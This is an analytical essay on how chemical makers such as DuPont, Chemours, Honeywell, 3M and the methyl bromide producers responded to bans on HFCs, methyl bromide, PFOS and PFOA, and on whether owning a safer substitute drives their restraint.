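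Honeywell and Chemours' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. It said that the companies and their suppliers had invested more than $1 billion in safer replacements, and that the ruling "perversely rewards the companies who did nothing." The HFC makers' *Brief in Opposition for Respondents Mexichem Fluor, Inc. and Arkema Inc* called the other side "rent-seekers" who wanted the government to shut out competing products. It also mocked the EPA's reading of the law, saying it would let the agency order companies in 2115 to replace an eleventh generation of chemicals that don't harm ozone with a twelfth.

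The HFC makers had a reasonable argument about motive. Several companies, including both sides in the case, had developed HFOs or other competitors to HFCs years before the 2015 ban, so the ban could not have prompted the research. But the companies may have expected some kind of limit, as DuPont did when it resumed its work on CFC substitutes in 1986, and bringing a chemical to market costs much more than identifying it. Honeywell and Chemours stood to gain from the ban, but it would also have reduced warming, so the charge of rent-seeking can be true without the ban being a bad idea.

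The same passage in the brief counts against the claim that owning a safer substitute is *sufficient* for restraint. Mexichem and Arkema had developed alternatives to HFCs and still went to court to keep selling HFCs, presumably because they expected to earn more from HFCs than from the alternatives. Chemours was also still selling R-404A, an HFC blend, in 2018. It wanted a law that would remove HFCs from the whole market at once, and until then it sold both HFCs and their replacements.

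The EPA, by then under the Trump administration, sided with the HFC makers in opposing Supreme Court review, according to Climate Case Chart's *Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. EPA*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in October 2018 (*Honeywell Int'l Inc. v. Mexichem Fluor Inc*, 2018). A month later Chemours, Honeywell and NRDC (2018) filed a joint brief in a follow-up case, which is rare for the kind of alliance between businesses and campaigners that Yandle calls "bootleggers and Baptists".

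Congress then gave the EPA the authority that the court had found it lacked. The American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act of December 2020 let the agency cut the production and use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036. Both Republicans and Democrats supported the act, partly because firms that made the alternatives had factories in many states. Courthouse News' *US Embarks on 85% Slash of Ubiquitous Super-Pollutant* reported that the cooling equipment industry's trade group had joined 35 other industry and environmental organizations in asking the EPA to act. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022.

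### Chemours and the natural refrigerants

In May 2017, while the *Mexichem* case was before the appeals court, Chemours's chief executive, Mark Vergnano, met Scott Pruitt, the head of the EPA. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, later obtained the company's letter requesting the meeting, and The Intercept reported its contents. Chemours wanted quick approval for its HFOs and help to "protect significant new U.S. investments the company has made." It was particularly concerned about "natural" refrigerants such as propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide.

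The letter conceded that these might be the better choice for some equipment, but described them as inefficient, expensive to run and severely unsafe. The Intercept calls this largely incorrect, and Keilly Witman, a consultant who used to work at the EPA, said Chemours had taken problems in small areas and applied them to the whole field. On safety, The Intercept points out that HFOs are also flammable, but this answer is incomplete because HFOs are much harder to ignite than propane.

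The environmental comparison depends on which HFO product Chemours is selling. Many are blends that still contain HFCs:

| Coolant | Type | Heat trapped, compared with carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| R-404A | HFC blend | 3,922 times |
| Opteon XP40 (Chemours) | HFO blend | 1,282 times |
| Opteon XP10 (Chemours) | HFO blend | 573 times |
| HFO-1234yf | Pure HFO | 4 times |
| Propane, isobutane, ammonia, carbon dioxide | Natural | 0 to 4 times |

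A supermarket that switched from R-404A to XP40, an HFO blend, would cut the warming from each leaked kilogram by about two thirds. Switching to carbon dioxide would avoid nearly all of that warming but would usually require a new system, while HFO blends often work in existing equipment. A blend could therefore be sensible for a store with ten-year-old equipment but a poor choice for a new building.

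Natural refrigerants have few powerful advocates. Helena Molin Valdés, who ran the secretariat of a UN-hosted climate coalition, told The Intercept that they are cheap and earn low margins, so no large industry promotes them. The only American employee of Shecco, a company that advocates for them, said that facing the chemical firms was like being a minnow against a whale. This fits Puller's model, in which no firm has a special reason to lobby for a technology that everyone can copy.

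Governments can make up for this. Swiss law had made carbon dioxide the standard coolant in supermarkets by 2018, and Japan subsidized natural refrigerants. In the United States, environmental groups helped the HFO makers attack HFCs, but some, including Greenpeace, did not want HFOs to replace them.

### American HFC limits in 2026

Under the AIM Act, the EPA cuts the total supply of HFCs by issuing fewer allowances each year, and it can forbid HFCs in particular kinds of new equipment. A 2023 rule required supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses to stop buying new HFC systems in 2026 or 2027, but in May 2026 the Trump administration gave them five or six more years. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026) describes the old deadlines as "burdensome and unrealistic."

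Manufacturers that had prepared for the old deadlines objected to the delay. John Hurst, who runs the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, said it rewarded firms that had not invested and punished those that had (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda*). He expected foreign manufacturers to use the extra years to sell old designs in the United States. Solstice Advanced Materials, the HFO business that Honeywell spun off in 2025, asked the EPA for shorter extensions. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket systems that run on carbon dioxide, had tripled its workforce at one factory to be ready for the original dates. The makers of HFOs and of systems that use natural refrigerants were on the same side because both lose sales when a store buys another HFC system.

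The EPA estimated that the delay would save $976 million by 2050. Chemnick reports that this estimate fully counted only the lower purchase price of HFC equipment and left out the losses of manufacturers that had invested in alternatives. Hillphoenix also argued that the delay would raise prices. The supply of HFCs continues to shrink under the allowance system, and stores that install HFC equipment now will compete for what is left. Allowance holders would gain from the shortage, as the EPA expected CFC producers to gain after 1987.

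In June 2026 the Alliance and the equipment makers' trade group sued the EPA for loosening the HFC limits. They say manufacturers cannot recover what they spent to comply, and they have asked for a schedule that could bring a ruling in 2027 (Cheuk, 2026, *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback*). The Alliance is the newer name of the lobby group that DuPont helped found in 1980 to fight limits on CFCs. The group's members in 2018 included Chemours, Honeywell and Daikin.

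The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and more than a dozen other states filed a petition against the same rule in July. Alta Refrigeration, a Georgia manufacturer, has sued for the opposite reason, because it thinks the EPA should have loosened the rules further (McKenna 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*). The AIM Act itself looks more secure. A refrigerants company asked the Supreme Court to strike down the part that lets the EPA decide who gets most of the allowances (Bloomberg Law 2026, *Supreme Court Asked to Settle Refrigerants Regulation Dispute*), but the court declined to hear the case in June (Kurt 2026, *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

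Honeywell and Chemours defended the 2015 ban but could not save it, and the Alliance's support did not stop the 2026 delay. Firms with a substitute will defend a rule, as Oye and Maxwell would predict, but a government that wants lower prices for grocers can still weaken it.

### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

European limits on HFCs go further than American ones. Under a regulation that took effect in 2024, the European Union will end new supplies of HFCs by 2050. But the more serious threat to Chemours in Europe concerns HFOs.

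HFO-1234yf breaks down in the air within days, almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which rain carries into rivers and groundwater. TFA hardly breaks down at all and is very difficult to remove from drinking water, so the worry is that HFOs will add to a lasting buildup. It can be toxic to aquatic plants, and researchers are still studying its long-term effects on people. The Intercept cites a 2015 study in which TFA in Beijing's water had risen 17-fold in a decade, and a Norwegian Environment Agency report that recommended phasing out HFOs. HFOs can't have caused most of the Beijing increase, because they were only starting to replace HFCs at the time. Some HFCs also produce TFA, though a much smaller share of HFC-134a turns into it.

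European regulators are considering a restriction on PFAS, the family of persistent fluorine compounds that includes PFOA. It would cover HFO-1234yf, now the standard refrigerant in new cars. Car makers' associations from Germany and Japan want at least 13 more years for light electric vehicles and 20 for all others. In September 2026 Chemours backed a minimum of 13 years, according to Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026). In its own release, published as Europa Press' *Chemours respalda ampliar el plazo de transición de los refrigerantes fluorados* (2026), Chemours refers to a transition beyond 2040.

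Chemours's reasons resemble DuPont's in 1990. Chemours says there is no drop-in substitute, and that even the nearly drop-in change from HFC-134a to HFO-1234yf took more than 15 years. Propane is highly flammable, and carbon dioxide needs high-pressure parts and can shorten an electric car's range in hot weather. These difficulties are real, and the car makers have no HFOs to protect. But some manufacturers were already putting carbon dioxide systems into cars in 2018, so the technology is more developed than the substitutes for CFC-12 were in 1987.

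Propane and carbon dioxide are the only coolants outside the PFAS family that car makers are now evaluating, and Chemours owns neither. DuPont could give up CFCs in 1988 because it expected to sell their replacements, and Chemours could support a ban on HFCs in 2015 for the same reason. If PFAS coolants are restricted, Chemours has no obvious replacement to sell. The European Chemicals Agency should deliver its final opinion on the proposed restriction by the end of 2026, and the member states will then vote on it.

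## Methyl bromide: producers with no replacement to sell

The makers of methyl bromide have been in Chemours's position since 1992, when the members of the Montreal Protocol added the pesticide to the treaty, which already covered CFCs. These companies had no replacement to sell, which makes their case the closest available comparison with DuPont's.

### A gas that sterilizes soil

Growers inject methyl bromide about two feet into the ground before planting to kill weeds, fungi, insects, roundworms and rodents, and cover the field with plastic. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, 50 to 95 percent of the gas still eventually escapes into the air. Its bromine destroys ozone about 40 times as fast as chlorine does. Methyl bromide also breaks down much sooner than CFCs, so cutting its use helps the ozone layer quickly. In the mid-1990s the treaty's advisers estimated that ending its use by 2001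 would do more good than any other measure still available.

In 1991 the United States used about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide, almost 40 percent of the world total. Half of that went to two crops, tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California, where 90 percent of American strawberries grow. Great Lakes Chemical and Ethyl Corporation made the gas in the United States, Rhône-Poulenc and Atochem in France, and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel. Atochem also made CFCs, for which it did have replacements.

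No other product did everything methyl bromide did. Chloropicrin works well against fungi and 1,3-dichloropropene against roundworms. Growers could also steam the soil, heat it in the sun under clear plastic, rotate their crops or plant resistant varieties. Other companies sold the chemicals, and nobody owned the farming methods. Suppliers often sold methyl bromide mixed with chloropicrin, so some of them had a stake in one partial replacement. But Jonathan Banks, who co-chaired the treaty's expert committee on methyl bromide, said the industry "produces no alternatives and therefore has no business interest in alternatives."

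### A deadline that moved

In 1992 the American government proposed that industrial countries stop using methyl bromide by 2000. France and Israel opposed any limits, and the treaty's members agreed only to freeze production at its 1991 level. American law was stricter, because the Clean Air Act gave the EPA about seven years to end production of any newly listed chemical of this kind. In December 1993 the agency set a deadline of 2001.

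The treaty's members agreed in 1995 on a 2010 deadline for industrial countries. In 1997 they moved the deadline up to 2005, with cuts of 25 percent in 1999, 50 percent in 2001 and 70 percent in 2003. Developing countries had until 2015. American growers would still have lost access to methyl bromide four years before their competitors in Europe, and in October 1998 Congress forbade the EPA to end production before 2005.

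Bills to delay the CFC phaseout had failed in Congress three years earlier, when the big producers had new factories for CFC substitutes to protect. No large company had a comparable investment that depended on phasing out methyl bromide. The growers also had a better argument, since they were asking Congress to match the treaty's timetable, while the CFC bills would have departed from it.

### How the critical-use exemption worked

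The 1997 agreement let governments request more methyl bromide for "critical" uses after the deadline. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2015) sets out the two main conditions. Losing the gas had to cause "a significant market disruption," and the user had to have no technically and economically feasible alternative that was acceptable for health and the environment. Users also had to limit emissions, and a government could allow new production only if existing stocks were insufficient. CFC exemptions were much harder to get because a use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society, a standard that strawberry growing probably would not have met.

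American growers' associations applied to the EPA, which examined their data and consulted the Department of Agriculture. The State Department then sent a national request to the treaty's secretariat. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, the expert body that Banks had co-chaired, questioned the government and recommended an amount. The treaty's members decided, and the EPA turned their decision into a rule. Each round took about three years. For 2016, the EPA invited applications in May 2013 and issued the rule in October 2015.

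The government and the committee therefore both judged whether an alternative was feasible. According to UNEP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), the committee could recommend less than a government wanted if it thought alternatives were available. But the members had let each government decide what counted as a market disruption.

### Who judged the alternatives

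The sociologist Brian Gareau argues that industry ties distorted these judgements. In 1994 the committee had 65 members, including producers with no plans to sell anything but methyl bromide. They and many users fought to have its first report conclude that there were no alternatives. The report found instead that less than 10 percent of 1991 use lacked a viable alternative, and they attacked it when it appeared. A year later most members thought a 50 percent cut by 2001 was feasible, while others thought the feasible cut was only a few percent or as much as 100 percent.

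CFC producers had also sat on the treaty's technical committees. According to Parson's history, which Gareau draws on, the organizers kept these companies out in 1989 because they expected obstruction, then let them in and encountered none. The methyl bromide producers, however, were obstructive. This is good evidence that owning a substitute affects how firms behave, because the two groups worked under the same treaty and in similar committees, and differed mainly in whether they had replacements to sell.

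The producers did not control the committee's conclusions, though. In 1998 it reported that alternatives existed for 95 percent of uses and could not name any crop that needed methyl bromide. In 2003 it found that alternatives were technically and economically viable for all strawberry and tomato growing.

According to Gareau, the American government then countered the committee's findings with studies of particular growing areas. It supported its case with economic work from the University of California, Davis, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission. That work estimated how much money some growers would lose and how much of their market would go to competitors elsewhere. The economists Stephen DeCanio and Catherine Norman looked instead at society as a whole and found the phaseout worthwhile. Norman also calculated that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs given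 in the American request.

Both sides could be right, since a rule can benefit the public and still hurt strawberry growers. The phrase "market disruption" let the government treat the growers' losses as decisive. When the treaty's members refused the American request in 2003, the US delegation warned that the refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international agreements, and the members later gave way.

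### American exemptions from 2005 to 2016

The figures for American exemptions in the first two years come from Pesticide Action Network, a campaign group. The 2007 figure comes from an announcement carried by SeedQuest, the 2008 figure from PCT's *EPA Authorizes Critical Uses of Methyl Bromide for 2008*, and the last two from the EPA.

| Year | Tonnes | Share of 1991 use | What the figure counts |
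|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,500 | 37% | Approved under the treaty |
| 2006 | 8,075 | 32% | Approved under the treaty |
| 2007 | 6,231 | 24% | Authorized by the EPA |
| 2008 | 4,814 | 19% | Authorized by the EPA |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% | Produced or imported |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% | Approved under the treaty |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% | No exemption |

In 2004, the treaty allowed production equal to 30 percent of 1991 use. The exemption for 2005, the year of the supposed phaseout, was larger than that. Some of the exempted gas came from stocks. According to the EPA, American companies held almost 13,000 tonnes at the end of 2004, or half a year's use at the 1991 rate. Exemptions for all industrial countries then fell from 5,255 tonnes in 2009 to 611 in 2013. UNEP warns that this fall does not prove that growers had switched, because they may have been using up old stocks. But by the end of 2014 the American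 stockpile was down to 158 tonnes, so it could no longer supply much use beyond the exemptions.

Tomatoes had the largest share of the American methyl bromide exemption for 2007, at 2,065 tonnes compared with 1,476 for strawberries, according to UNEP's *Decision XVII/9*. By 2016 only California strawberries and dry-cured ham were still exempt. The EPA turned down Florida's tomato and strawberry growers because it thought they had feasible alternatives. The California growers had bought less than expected in 2014, leaving 86 tonnes unsold, and were moving to chloropicrin. The government requested no exemption for them for 2017. Ham producers could go on using leftover supplies.

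### Methyl iodide

Methyl iodide was the closest thing to a drop-in substitute. It kills a similar range of pests, and most of it breaks down before reaching the ozone layer. It belonged to a newcomer, the Tokyo company Arysta LifeScience, which sold it as Midas. The EPA registered it in 2007, and 48 states followed. Arysta now had the same reason as DuPont to want the older product off the market.

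On 20 March 2012 Arysta LifeScience stopped all American sales of iodomethane. Arysta LifeScience (2012) attributed the decision to an internal review and to the product's "economic viability in the U.S.", and promised to keep supporting it in other countries where it was still profitable. That November, the company agreed with the EPA to end all agricultural use by the end of the year, according to EPA's *Voluntary Cancellation to End Iodomethane Use* (2012). It could still make the chemical for export until December 2015.

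Arysta asked to cancel its own registrations for methyl iodide; the EPA did not ban the chemical. EPA's *Iodomethane; Notice of Receipt of Request to Voluntarily Cancel Iodomethane Pesticide Registrations* (2012) cites a provision that lets a company cancel its own registration at any time. The agency shortened the public comment period at Arysta's request, though it could also have done so by finding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk to the environment. Earthjustice and other groups had petitioned for a ban in 2010, and the EPA planned to answer them only after the cancellation.

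Opponents, such as Gilje in *HUGE Win! Arysta pulls methyl iodide nationwide*, instead credit six years of objections from scientists, along with farmworkers and other campaigners who feared that the chemical caused cancer. Both explanations could be true, because public opposition can scare off customers and make a pesticide unprofitable. But Arysta left a market where it saw no profit and stayed in others, so its withdrawal was not restraint in the sense used here.

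The exemptions may also have hurt Arysta. When methyl iodide came on the market, growers could still get thousands of tonnes a year of methyl bromide, which they knew and trusted. Arysta's position resembled that of the invented firm whose substitute earns only 40 while the dangerous product remains on sale.

The phaseout continued after the loss of methyl iodide. The EPA's practice was to allow more methyl bromide when an alternative left the market, but never more than the treaty's members had approved, and the approved amounts kept falling.

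### Why it took so long

Part of the delay was technical. Congressional Research Service (2006) reported that chemical companies could not foresee effective chemical substitutes for every use in the near term, and that growers might have to accept treatments that worked less well and cost more. Soils and pests vary, so a method that works in one place may fail in another. Ham producers still had no good alternative in 2015. But these technical limits explain the last few percent better than they explain the 9,500 tonnes in 2005, since China was by then the world's largest strawberry producer and used very little methyl bromide.

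The halon phase-out is another reason to doubt the technical explanation. Industrial countries stopped producing these firefighting chemicals around the start of 1994, before chemical replacements were fully on the market. They managed it by avoiding unnecessary discharges and drawing on a large existing stock.

The producers' lack of a replacement explains their obstruction in the committee and why no big chemical company lobbied for an earlier phase-out date, the way DuPont did for CFCs in 1991. It does not explain why Europe moved faster than the United States, because the French producers had no replacement either. The European Union decided in 1999 to end the use of methyl bromide in 2005, and its exemptions for 2007 came to about 700 tonnes, compared with more than 6,000 for the United States.

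The growers' political strength fits that difference better. As in Mancur Olson's account of collective action, a few growers in two states stood to lose a lot, while everyone else stood to gain a little from a thicker ozone layer. The strawberry growers had a commission that could pay for research, and the Department of Agriculture supported them. Refrigerator makers had also disliked losing CFCs, but their suppliers had decided to switch and had a substitute to sell them. The strawberry growers' suppliers wanted to keep selling methyl bromide. Their not owning a substitute therefore probably mattered most because it left the growers without a powerful opponent in their own supply chain.

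Oye and Maxwell would have compensated the losers. In effect the exemptions did this, with extra years of methyl bromide in place of money.

### A binding rule without producer support

The producers never gave up methyl bromide voluntarily. Four companies, including Great Lakes, still received American production allowances for 2016. But the phaseout succeeded without their support. The number of American industries for which the government sought exemptions fell from 17 for 2006 to one for 2017. According to UNEP's *2026 TEAP Progress Report* (2026), the phaseout of non-exempt uses is complete worldwide. No government applied for a critical-use exemption in 2026. Canada, one of the last to apply, wanted less than three tonnes for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island.

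The delay harmed the ozone layer. From 2005 to 2014, exemptions for industrial countries totalled about 59,000 tonnes of methyl bromide, more than two years of American use at the 1991 rate. A binding rule can end a product whose makers have no replacement to sell, but here the United States took 12 years longer than planned.

The rule also left a large gap, because the treaty does not limit methyl bromide used for quarantine or preshipment treatment. Quarantine treatment targets pests that a country officially wants to keep out. Fumigating logs to kill wood-boring insects is a typical example. Exporters carry out preshipment treatment within 21 days of shipping to meet official requirements. The world used about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024, including roughly 1,600 in the United States. UNEP notes that the United States is the only country to count the treatment of nursery soil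 before planting as quarantine. Other countries treated this as an ordinary farm use and phased it out.

Growers had to justify a critical-use exemption for each year with new evidence, while the quarantine exemption has no end date. This may be why only the quarantine exemption has lasted. The amount of methyl bromide in the air has hardly fallen since 2019, partly because of quarantine use and perhaps also unreported use.

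National rules can reduce quarantine use too. New Zealand cut its methyl bromide consumption from 857 tonnes in 2021 to 26 tonnes in 2024, as exporters responded to tighter exposure limits by stripping bark from logs, recapturing the gas and using phosphine instead. Some of the treatment moved to India.

The only remaining American producer of methyl bromide has said it will stop making the gas at the end of 2026, according to UNEP. This could be a case of restraint by a firm with no substitute to sell, but UNEP gives no motive, and stricter limits on workers' exposure are making the gas more expensive to use.

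## PFOS and PFOA: 3M stopped and DuPont started

In May 2000 the American manufacturer 3M announced that it would stop making the chemicals PFOS and PFOA, although it could legally have kept selling them. 3M did stop, but its customer DuPont then began making PFOA itself.

Both chemicals belong to the PFAS family, whose molecules contain chains of carbon atoms bonded to fluorine. These bonds are so strong that the chemicals resist heat, oil and water and hardly break down in nature. They also build up in blood, so even small amounts in drinking water can pose a risk over time. An independent panel of scientists later linked PFOA to six conditions, including kidney cancer, testicular cancer and thyroid disease. Regulators worry about such chemicals because the harm may take decades to appear, and ending production then does not remove what factories have already released.

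### What 3M gave up in 2000

The phaseout covered many Scotchgard stain repellents, grease-resistant coatings for food packaging, and firefighting foams. 3M (2000) put these products at about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million, and expected a one-time charge of about $200 million. Its shares rose by $4.125 that day to $90.06, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*. But in the same press release, 3M forecast better earnings for 2001 than analysts expected, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the phaseout.

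3M had received warnings for more than twenty years. Shapira and Zingales note that in 1978 it cut short a study of PFOS in rhesus monkeys after 20 days because every exposed animal had died. According to a Minnesota Public Radio timeline (2005), the company discovered both chemicals in the blood supply in 1997 and became aware in 1999 that they were toxic, persistent and accumulating. In February 2000 Rich Purdy, a 3M scientist, resigned, partly because the company had not reported all its findings to the EPA. Three months later 3M announced the phaseout, but still called the products safe.

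The EPA had little power to force 3M to stop. *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS* (Higgins, 2003) explains that for a chemical already on the market, the law required the agency to prove an "unreasonable risk." The EPA had tried to do this for asbestos, with much more evidence than it had against PFOS. It spent nearly ten years and compiled a 45,000-page record, but a court still struck down the ban.

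Even without a ban, the EPA could put pressure on 3M by telling the public that a toxic chemical in carpets and microwave popcorn bags was building up in people's bodies. Two days after the announcement, the agency said it had pushed 3M to find a solution once the company's own tests showed a possible risk (Barboza, 2000, *EPA says it pressured 3M over Scotchgard chemical*). Higgins thinks 3M cared most about its reputation as an environmentally responsible company. That is plausible for a maker of household brands, but he wrote before lawsuits revealed most of the internal documents, and he describes 3M as more forthcoming than Purdy found it.

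3M had partial replacements for PFOS. Within months, 3M and several other manufacturers introduced many alternatives, though some uses still had none. 3M's replacements included other PFAS, according to PFAS Project's *Fayetteville, North Carolina*. PFOA is a better test of whether a firm will show restraint when it doesn't own a substitute, because 3M does not appear to have had a replacement to offer DuPont, its main known customer for the chemical.

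### DuPont starts making PFOA

DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M since 1951 and used it to make Teflon in West Virginia. In autumn 2002 it began producing its own at Fayetteville, North Carolina. DuPont's *Historical Use* attributes this to the needs of customers "with critical applications" and says no replacements existed at the time.

DuPont knew about the legal risk. In November 2000 one of its lawyers, John Bowman, warned that the company could lose a class action over contaminated drinking water. He recommended "getting out in front and acting responsibly" to limit punitive damages, according to the Associated Press article *Court unseals memos concerning suit over chemical contamination*. Residents near the West Virginia plant filed such a suit in 2001, and DuPont opened the new production line in 2002. Three months after the line opened, DuPont told state officials that PFOA had seeped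 into the groundwater under the Fayetteville plant. The public did not learn of this until 2005.

### Why polluting could pay

Shapira and Zingales use internal documents to reconstruct DuPont's 1984 decision to keep using PFOA. By then the company had monitored seven pregnant workers exposed to PFOA, and two of their babies had birth defects of the eyes and nostrils. DuPont had also found the chemical in local tap water. Its executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but burn off the emissions, or carry on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop, but carried on as before and expanded production.

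The figures below are estimates in 1984 dollars, with later sums discounted to that year.

| What DuPont or its neighbours stood to gain or lose | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profit from continuing to use PFOA | $760 million to $1.5 billion |
| Cost of an incinerator for the emissions | $18.8 million |
| Harm to the health of nearby residents | $369 million |
| Penalties and settlements that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

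The profit estimate starts from the $100–200 million a year that DuPont's managers thought replacing PFOA would put at risk. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The harm estimate is deliberately low because it counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people living closest to the plant and leaves out environmental damage. Even by that estimate, the incinerator would have cost about a twentieth as much as the harm.

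DuPont's shareholders would have paid for the incinerator, but most of the harm from PFOA fell on others. The company eventually paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8 percent a year, the return on short-term government debt in 1984, which reduces them to about $100 million. Their 19 percent threshold for the chance of punishment is the incinerator's $19 million cost divided by that $100 million. The threshold is probably too low, because DuPont had already emitted PFOA for 33 years and an incinerator could not have prevented claims over those emissions.

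Giving up PFOA entirely made even less financial sense. On the same figures, DuPont would have lost about $1.1 billion in profit to avoid $100 million in penalties. Even if punishment had been certain, the penalties would have had to be about eleven times as large to justify stopping.

Nobody knows what chance of punishment the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales argue that it must have been low, because the plaintiffs' success depended on four strokes of luck:

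- Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.
- DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could search them.
- West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people exposed to a toxic chemical to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill.
- Bilott's team used settlement money to pay residents $400 each for blood tests and interviews, and the resulting study of 65,000 people established the links to disease.

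Four independent events with even odds would all happen only about 6 percent of the time. That is the chance of the particular route by which DuPont got caught. Other lawyers, leaks or studies might have exposed it another way, so treating 6 percent as its overall chance of getting caught relies too much on hindsight.

The 1984 calculation also can't fully explain why DuPont started making PFOA in 2002. By then a lawsuit was under way, so delay offered much less protection. But DuPont had already emitted PFOA for 51 years and would owe damages for that whether or not it stopped. A firm deciding whether to continue should count only the additional liability from continuing, which may be a small part of the total, so a long history of pollution can weaken the financial case for stopping.

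### Eight firms and GenX

In January 2006 the EPA asked eight companies to cut PFOA in their emissions and products by 95 percent by 2010 and to work towards eliminating it by 2015. They were Arkema, Asahi, BASF (as successor to Ciba), Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, Solvay Solexis and 3M with its Dyneon business. All eight agreed within two months, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* on the programme. 3M had stopped supplying PFOA, but after the first progress reports of October 2007 it was still planning to introduce a substitute for making some of its own products (Reliable Plant's *EPA: Manufacturers release substantially less PFOA*).

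The agreement was voluntary, but the main competitors made the same promise, which reduced the disadvantage of acting alone. DuPont also had new reasons to join. It had recently settled the class action for a reported $107 million, plus studies and medical monitoring valued at about $350 million, and had paid the EPA $16.5 million for failing to disclose information about the risks.

Companies had developed more than 150 replacement chemicals by the time the EPA reported on the 2010 goal, according to Thomasnet's *Voluntary Effort Makes Progress in Reducing LCPFCs, PFOA*. All eight companies say they met the final goal. Most switched to alternatives, and some left the PFAS industry. This supports the weaker claim that owning a substitute helps, though the programme gives no way to separate the effect of the substitutes from that of the lawsuits.

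DuPont's replacement was GenX, another PFAS with a shorter carbon chain. Shapira and Zingales date the switch to 2013, while DuPont says it completed its phaseout in 2015. GenX was supposed to be less persistent, but in 2016 The Intercept reported that it caused cancer in laboratory animals. Shapira and Zingales, citing Bartley and Fairbrother's *Tackling toxins* (2025), write that scientists have found that shorter-chain PFAS accumulate less in the body but may be more toxic. The long-term effects of GenX on people remain uncertain.

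*Unintentional role of regulation in regrettable substitution case of PFAS* describes such replacements as a common response to changing rules. If regulators restrict one PFAS at a time, a producer can move to a related molecule that the rules do not yet cover. Owning a substitute made it easier for DuPont to give up PFOA, but also gave the company a reason to stay in a business with the same basic problem. Similarly, HFO makers now defend coolants that leave a persistent acid in water.

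### 3M leaves the whole family

In December 2022, 3M promised to stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025 and to "work to discontinue" their use in its products by then. 3M (2022) reported annual sales of about $1.3 billion from the PFAS it made, with a margin of about 16 percent before interest, tax and depreciation, or roughly $208 million a year. It expected the exit to cost between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion, mostly from writing down assets.

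3M did not have replacements ready for all of this business. It told investors that it might not find acceptable substitutes, or that those it found might not sell as well as it hoped. It gave tightening regulation and "changing stakeholder expectations" as its reasons for leaving, while maintaining that companies could make and use PFAS safely.

3M met the manufacturing deadline. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reports that the exit eliminated 1,200 jobs and affected more than 22,000 items the company made or used. The other part of the promise is far from complete. The campaign group ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) counts almost 7,000 products from which 3M has removed PFAS, mostly abrasives and tapes, and about 14,000 that still contain them. 3M said in its February 2026 annual filing that it might continue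 to buy parts that contain PFAS, such as batteries, circuit boards and seals.

3M agreed on 3 November 2026 to pay up to $7.35 billion to as many as 120,000 people who say that PFAS from firefighting foam and other products made them ill. It had already agreed to pay American public water systems more than $10 billion (Boone 2026, *3M agrees to pay more than $7 billion to settle 'forever chemical'*). 3M does not admit liability in the new deal and can cancel it if too few people sign on.

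### Can liability replace a substitute?

3M's record suggests that liability can keep a firm out of a dangerous business even when it has no safer product to sell. The water settlement alone equals nearly 50 years of earnings from PFAS at the 2022 rate. Much of that money pays for past pollution, but a company facing claims on this scale has good reason to avoid polluting more. Unlike Arysta, which withdrew methyl iodide from an unprofitable market, 3M gave up a business that still made money before legal costs, and those costs came from the danger of the chemicals.

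It is harder to show that liability caused 3M's exit in 2000. Higgins concluded that it was at most a minor factor, and a 3M representative told him the company was not really worried about it. Higgins thought PFOS was unlikely ever to become a "hazardous substance" under the federal clean-up law. If 3M judged the risk as he did, liability cannot have been a major reason for its exit. The EPA gave both PFOS and PFOA that status in 2024.

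He also saw why liability might have mattered, though. An injured person only has to show that a product more likely than not caused harm, a much lower standard than the EPA faced for a ban. Since PFOS persists, new evidence could support lawsuits for decades. The case for liability as a motive is much stronger for 3M's 2022 decision, which came after years of litigation. But regulators were also tightening their rules, so either could explain the decision.

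DuPont's lawyers expected serious liability, yet the company still started making PFOA. 3M sold PFOA to other companies and could give it up at modest cost, while DuPont needed it for all its Teflon production. To deter a firm, liability therefore has to be large compared with what the firm earns from the chemical and from products made with it.

Delay reduces the cost of liability for 3M too, though by less. The company will pay the $7.35 billion November settlement over nine years, and it estimates the present value of those payments at $5.8 billion, about a fifth less (EconoTimes, *3M Agrees to a $7.35 Billion PFAS Injury Settlement Over Nine Years*, 2026).

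The early exit did not protect 3M from liability for what it had already sold, but it helped the company for a while. The EPA and Greenpeace praised the decision, and The Intercept's *Lawsuits Charge That 3M Knew About the Dangers of PFCs* (2016) argues that the exit partly explains why DuPont got most of the blame for PFOA. Firms have less reason to stop early if they expect to pay as much either way.

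The claim that a firm must own a safer substitute before it will show restraint looks doubtful after this case. 3M stopped supplying PFOA even though it had no replacement to sell to DuPont, and it stayed out of that business for the next two decades. Still, this was a small sacrifice for a company with $16 billion in sales, and by 2007 3M was developing a substitute for its own use. 3M's exit from all PFAS is a harder test, but by late 2026 it had lasted less than a year.

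### Whether the danger fell

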